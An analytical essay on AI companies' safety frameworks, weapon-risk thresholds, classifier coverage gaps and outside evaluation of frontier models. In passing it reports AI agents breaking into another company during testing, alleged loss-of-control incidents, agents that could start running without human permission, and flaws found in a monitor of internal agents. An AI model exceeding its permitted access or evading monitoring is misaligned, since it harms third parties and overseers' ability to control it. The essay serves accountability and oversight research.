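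Suppose there is a 35% chance that a model is above the threshold, and that such a model raises the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths is then 0.35 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000, or 3.5 a year. If the company is wrong about the increase in risk by a factor of ten, this estimate will be too, but readers could see which assumption mattered and dispute it.

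One commenter on Greenblatt's argument couldn't imagine a company's lawyers approving a statement about expected deaths, even if the benefits of release were clearly greater. That is probably true, but it explains the companies' silence without justifying it. Another commenter worried that publicity about dangerous abilities would encourage people to try them out, some just from curiosity, and suggested that companies report to an outside body that could decide what to publish. This is a good reason not to disclose which tasks a model can help with, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall estimate, since companies now openly say that their models might be dangerous.

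Greenblatt thought the expected harm from these models was small compared with the risk from later ones. He still considered the decisions important, partly because a company that handles a small risk badly is more likely to handle a large one badly. Some of the decisions also lasted a long time. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published nine months after Sonnet 4's release, lists it as the most capable of the company's models that had only the lesser protections. The report describes Sonnet 4 as noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Claude Opus 4.6.

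Anthropic has since published some numbers of the kind Greenblatt wanted. Its August 2026 risk report breaks the danger from novel weapons into steps (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful group's weapon is used at 5–20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the total would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the low and high estimates that thezvi cites.

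Thezvi thinks some of these figures are too low, particularly the chance that someone releases a finished weapon by accident. He also points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. Capability tests are supposed to inform the estimate of that chance, but a range of 1–10% doesn't show how much of it comes from Anthropic's models.

### The cost of acting early

Safeguards can block people who mean no harm. Suppose one biology conversation in a million comes from an attacker, and a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 200. The company would then block about 5,000 harmless conversations for every one that came from an attacker. Many would be from students and researchers asking ordinary questions about pathogens, since those questions most resemble an attacker's.

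In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such a notice, a researcher might unknowingly rely on a worse answer. Companies can reduce the safeguards' effect on legitimate research by exempting vetted laboratories, though each exemption creates another way around the safeguards.

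The evidence that models help attackers was weak when the companies began to add protections. In two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024, people playing attackers didn't plan significantly better with the leading models of mid-2023. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and those models were old by 2025. But a later laboratory trial, in which novices used mid-2025 models, found no clear benefit either.

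The argument for early safeguards doesn't require strong evidence, because the possible harm is large. In a passage of the August report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars or more in expected damage. A model that raised the annual probability by only a hundredth of a percentage point would add billions of dollars to that figure. Nobody knows whether any model does so, but a company would need strong evidence that its model doesn't before dismissing the expected damage. A company can also loosen a classifier that proves too strict. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026, according to The Next Web.

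Evidence of attempted misuse came later, in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), which describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases included possible efforts to build biological weapons, which Anthropic says it blocked. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

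These cases show that some people want this kind of help, which sceptics could reasonably doubt in 2025. They don't show how much the models would have helped. The companies justified their 2025 precautions by the danger from extremists, but these cases involve state-sponsored developers, so they don't directly vindicate those precautions. Such developers have more money and expertise than the amateurs OpenAI was worried about, so the cases bear more on CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

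### How Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce experts |
| Whom it helps | Moderately resourced teams, for example with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
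| Damage the weapon could do | Far beyond COVID-19, as described in the February risk report | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new wording requires a model to give much more help, since even significant help doesn't count if the team still needs the specialist. But it also covers weapons that do less damage.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in one line of its update log, saying it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic also described the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

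Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which predates the change, gives some support to this description. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 partly because it couldn't tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to substitute for domain expertise. So the company was apparently using the idea of substitution before it rewrote the threshold.

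Anthropic used a stricter test in its February risk report and judged that Opus 4.6 wasn't yet at the level where it "could provide uplift to already well-resourced actors" producing novel weapons. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic said that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. In both reports it concluded that its models fell below the threshold it was using, but in August it no longer gave its February reason.

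"Significant uplift" and "significantly help" mean almost the same thing. On a plain reading, the August models may have crossed the old threshold, unless the uplift applied only to weapons less destructive than the old wording required. Anthropic could have settled the question by assessing its models against both versions for one reporting period. It published its report on Mythos 5 two weeks after the change, so the revision affected a decision it was about to make.

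The new threshold may still be the better one. By 2026 a capable model could speed up almost any scientific work, so a threshold that counted every significant speed-up might have applied to models that added little danger. Thezvi accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about considering only that one. A model could also make an attack more likely by solving a single technical problem for a team that already has good specialists.

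He also objects to how companies treat thresholds in general. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks companies should sometimes follow a rule they have come to regard as mistaken, despite the drawbacks, because otherwise an advance commitment has little value. He would accept relaxing a rule in some cases, but he wants much stronger grounds for doing so when a release is pending.

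If a model had reached CB-2, Anthropic's current policy would have required it to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers, but not to withdraw the model. Anthropic had already put much stricter biology classifiers on its newest public models. The larger consequence would have been for security. Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold have security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, but it doesn't commit to following that recommendation unless competitors do too. Announcing that a model had reached CB-2 would probably have forced Anthropic to admit that its own security fell short of its advice to the industry.

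Anthropic had also relaxed a safeguard requirement a year earlier. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it revised the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company couldn't meet the old standard, and considered the exemption dubious because outsiders can often hack an insider's account.

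### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, complained in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework still required. The group argued that because OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, it should have added protections against misalignment. Those protections are meant to catch a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

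OpenAI disputed this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified it in the model's safety report. According to that report, a developer needs the extra protections only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

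OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It assumed the model might have reached High in cybersecurity because it couldn't show otherwise, yet it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy without being able to show that conclusively. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence on autonomy than on hacking, but it would have needed to explain why that evidence was good enough. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

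Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if they were, OpenAI had written the framework and could have clarified it before the release. In the card's introduction, OpenAI said that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a High model, and a reader could easily assume that these included the misalignment protections.

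The complaint had legal force because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires very little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

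The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place the misalignment protections for models it used widely inside the company. The incident doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But it does show the risk of waiting for a reliable test of autonomy before switching the protections on, because a model may act on its own first.

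The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern in which companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Nobody appears to have made a comparable complaint about safeguards that Google's framework required. Critics of Google mainly objected to late reports, missing information about safeguards and a security standard that Stein-Perlman thought too low. A company is less likely to break a framework that requires less, so the lack of such a complaint isn't evidence that Google's models were better protected.

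### Eleven months without classifiers

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's most important safeguard against biological misuse, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The company had first deployed models with the new protections at the start of that period. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that roughly 50,000 people had generated about 133 million exchanges on these human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web.

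The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging, so the system didn't record suspicious conversations or send them for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors' checks weren't "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the relatively unskilled people its safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

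Anthropic said in its February report that it manually vetted users who were exempt from the classifiers. When it wrote this, about 50,000 people it had not vetted were exempt. The company has since acknowledged that it didn't consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent on the platforms during the affected period.

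| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

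This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap on a large scale, but weaker evidence that no single careful attacker did. Anthropic said that a red-teaming job would have been a way in, and a red-teamer's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work. Staff read only about 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, so they would have had about an 8% chance of seeing a given transcript from a real attacker. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful questions, so it might have missed someone who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking parts.

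Anthropic also revised its February conclusion. It had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and it now says the risk at that time was low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". (In the same report, Anthropic separately raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low.)

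Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a sensible response, because the February rating depended on classifiers covering all the traffic that mattered, and Anthropic had just learned that it could be wrong about that coverage for eleven months. The revision doesn't mean that Anthropic found evidence of harm.

Tests of how well classifiers resist jailbreaks can't show whether the classifiers cover all traffic. Suppose they cover 98% of traffic and stop 95% of the dangerous requests they check. If dangerous requests were spread evenly, the classifiers would stop about 93% of them. But an attacker who finds an unprotected route can send every request through it, and the classifiers would stop none of them. Better classifiers wouldn't help, so a report that relies on safeguards needs evidence about coverage as well as resistance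 to jailbreaks. A developer could get some of this evidence by sending test requests through every route to its models and checking that the classifiers respond.

Similarly, if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, Thezvi would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them altogether rather than tricked them with a jailbreak. This had already happened in the spring of 2026, when the contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview could use it without biological classifiers blocking their requests. He still thinks it is reasonable for Anthropic to rate the current risk as low but not negligible, because few people want to carry out such an attack and many obstacles remain.

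Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by mid-August. OpenAI and Google may have found no such gap, may not have looked, or may have found one and kept it private.

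## How far outsiders can check the reports

Readers of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could not have discovered that the company's biological classifiers were off for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic didn't know this itself, so a reviewer with every document behind the report would probably have missed it. Someone working inside the company, with permission to send test requests through every route to its models, might have found the gap.

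Outsiders check what developers publish in these three ways, and each can detect different errors.

| Kind of check | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | Missing details, contradictions, and conclusions that don't follow from the published scores | Wrong or selective figures, and evidence the company has but didn't publish |
| Reviewing a report with confidential material | Summaries that misstate the evidence, and private evidence that strengthens or weakens the argument | Problems the company hasn't noticed, and documents it doesn't hand over |
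| Working inside the company | Faulty tests, gaps in safeguards, and differences between policy and practice | Anything outside the agreed access, and mistakes the evaluators share with the staff |

Anyone can read a company's public documents without its permission, so a reader who doubts Reed and colleagues' claim that three reports all failed seven of STREAM's criteria can check those reports. Readers are less able to check the findings of evaluators who work more closely with the company. METR can see far more working inside Anthropic than Stein-Perlman can by reading what the company publishes, but readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

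### The terms of METR's spring review

METR began reviewing the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report on 6 March 2026 and published its review on 8 May. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it.

From the confidential material, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer, an error no public reader could have found. In an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. All three depend on the company's cooperation, and a reviewer can ask only about things it has reason to suspect.

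Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, none of which it published in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an outside opinion on the strength of this evidence, but states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

Anthropic did not use its veto when METR published a review in which it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR also agreed that the risk was very low, so this case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if METR had called the model dangerous. When a company can block a review, readers who see no criticism can't tell whether the reviewers found no problems or the company suppressed their findings.

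METR published its review about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, too late to affect the release. The next reviews were no faster. Anthropic published its following risk report on 14 August, and METR reviewed two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November, nearly ten and twelve weeks later. Since Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, a review can appear shortly before the report it covers is replaced, though it can still improve the next report.

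### Four days with a new model

Evaluators who test a model before its release can influence the release decision, but they get very little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

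An evaluator with four days can run a question set but has little time to draw out the model's full capabilities, so a rushed test is better at flagging a possible danger than at ruling one out.

More access also creates risks, because each outsider who can use an unreleased model is another person from whom someone could steal access. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, treats managing such risks as a central challenge for outside evaluation. Evaluators can reduce them. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted information from most of its own staff.

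### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic said they would have access "comparable to an employee's". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff.

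On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

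These terms are much better for readers than the spring review's, because METR can now publish an unwelcome conclusion. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers. METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

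An outside reviewer would be especially useful for the conclusions about novel weapons, because they depend on a few experts' judgement, yet SecureBio, the reviewer Anthropic chose, has the weakest rights. Tight control over details is justified because they could help an attacker. But SecureBio could say whether it agrees with Anthropic without describing any biology, so that risk doesn't justify requiring approval for its overall verdict.

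Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator under powers set by law, and a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their conclusions, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The right to publish without a veto is a strong point in the approach's favour, but the quality of the oversight also depends largely on what Anthropic redacts and whether it lets critical evaluators stay.

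### What Anthropic redacted from METR's autumn findings

METR's investigation of Anthropic's research from August to October shows how much redactions can matter. It was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. METR said Anthropic gave it "unprecedented access to internal data", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

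METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further gains over the next 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in the second conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation (Infobae).

thezvi points out that readers can't judge the obstacles for themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat).

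His second reason is serious, since a public explanation could increase the danger METR was investigating. But it leaves the public with a conclusion from people who saw the evidence, and little of the evidence itself. That conclusion is still more credible than Anthropic's own word, and it would be more credible if a second group with the same access had independently reached a similar figure.

The investigation is also a weak test of whether Anthropic would allow a damaging report to be published. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, and news that its models were improving twice as fast might please investors even if it worried safety researchers.

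### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
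- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

Several researchers objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, and that it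 expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

Access to staff matters because, as Von Arx put it, staff "tell you what you're missing". An assessor who speaks only to approved people can check what the company thinks is important, but is less likely to hear about a problem nobody has written down.

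Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms. He thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and should get credit for acting without being forced to, but hasn't kept Altman's promise.

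The rule about employees' statements has some merit, because one person's informal remark may be wrong. But it could also suppress an accurate warning that only OpenAI can confirm. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is a useful compromise if Apollo exercises it.

None of the four projects examines OpenAI's biology or hacking scores. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so even a successful programme would leave most criticisms of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests unanswered. SecureBio and others still test for dangerous capabilities before release, under the tight deadlines described above.

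OpenAI had given outsiders closer access before. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. In October, one employee from each organisation reported finding new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents (METR). They could not have found these by reading a system card.

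### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

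Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believes he was actually dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

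The three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also urged it to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes the full statement.

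Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers say they don't know the details of the accusation. Korbak could have been authorised to speak to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have enforced a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient.

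Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with assessors, since anyone unsure which facts are confidential has good reason to say little. OpenAI's list of approved contacts might help by making clear who may speak, but it also gives the company a record of who spoke. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That does not appear to have happened, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month.

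### What Google has allowed

The most substantial outside review of Google also came from METR. In February and March 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. This was a large change for Google, which had at first declined to name its outside testers during the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute.

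METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside a company could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. METR presented the results for the industry as a whole and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers learn little about Google in particular. The exercise also didn't check the biology or cyber conclusions in Google's model reports.

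The companies could not veto METR's report, but they could redact information about themselves, and each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. The report names the four companies that stayed, but readers can't know whether another withdrew. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to maintain good relations.

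At the end of September 2026, Google signed the White House accord, in which six companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Google doesn't appear to have announced anything like METR's role at Anthropic.

The agreements so far compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Non-public material from Anthropic | Anthropic could veto the review |
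| METR's pilot with four companies | Best internal models and non-public information | Companies could redact or withdraw, but not block the report |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow investigation of one chapter | Anthropic must approve |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic can require limited redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions and withhold confirmation of staff statements |

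### Evaluators with ties to the companies

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this possible conflict of interest.

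On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. According to Clubic, Anthropic itself asks that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it could survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but the people running this project might still want to keep it.

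METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives free access to models and computing, which it says encourages "a cordial relationship". It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

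Several critics also help make the tests they criticise. SecureBio built the virology test that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used, and now reviews Anthropic's biology chapter. METR created RE-Bench, which Anthropic and Google used. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists models it has tested in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff from both organisations co-wrote STREAM. A group that builds a test has some reason to want companies to keep using it and to believe that its scores matter.

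This is a reason to look for other opinions, but neither group has so far behaved as if it were captured. SecureBio admits the limits of its own tests, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Experts with no ties at all would also be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and is a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come across each other during their careers.

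The field of outside evaluators is also small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Companies ran about 350 of these (68%) themselves. The same outside evaluators appeared in several companies' reports, and some received money from the developers they helped evaluate. Much of the outside funding came from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so evaluators who refuse company money may still depend on the same few donors.

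### Whether companies act on outside findings

An accurate check does little good if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examines whether companies act on outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

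They then narrowed these down to 211 adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They searched public documents for a specific response that the company explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response.

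Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that drew no public response. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or may not credit the outsider because its own staff had already found the same fault. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154 problems, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. Nobody could tell from public evidence, which is a good reason for companies to publish their responses.

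Casper and colleagues could document an effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries.

Outsiders may have more influence when a company asks for their advice before a release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but that is only one case.

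### Proposals and laws on audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to confidential information. It sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that has to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. If auditors used these levels, readers could distinguish a few days of testing from a long investigation without knowing the details of either contract.

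METR proposed minimum terms in October 2026 that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would address the main objection to OpenAI's programme.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, has backed legal protection for researchers who test public models in good faith, because companies' terms of service can deter them and some companies have suspended people who reported flaws. This would help researchers who can criticise a company without risking a contract with it, though they still couldn't test unreleased models.

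The companies accept the general case for outside evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) calls independent evaluations critical. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that few organisations can carry out rigorous, secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Both problems are real, but companies could reduce them by giving evaluators more time and predictable access.

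Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argues that evaluators will remain weak until a law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. NPR reported in September 2026 that no such law existed, but didn't mention Illinois's SB 315, which provides for independent audits. Other governments have mostly required disclosure or given themselves powers to investigate.

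| Measure | Date | What it does for outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Calls for a framework giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so |
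| White House accord | End of September 2026 | Six companies promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator, without a legal duty |

Under SB 53, a company can comply by reporting that outsiders played no part in its evaluations. The EU's powers go further, because the Commission can demand access to a model. But these powers help only if regulators decide to use them and have people who can run the tests.

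The American pre-release reviews could catch a danger early, but they do little to help readers check the companies' reports. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, and the order doesn't require the government to publish how it assesses models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as export-control rules have done for encryption and computing hardware.

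Two American bills would go further than the executive order. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that this market would attract engineers and auditors to a field whose experts now mostly work inside the companies. That could ease the shortage of evaluators, but verifiers who compete for developers' business would have the same conflict of interest as Accenture unless someone else chose or paid them.

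Outsiders can also obtain evidence through the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no assessor's contract covers, though usually long after the release in question.
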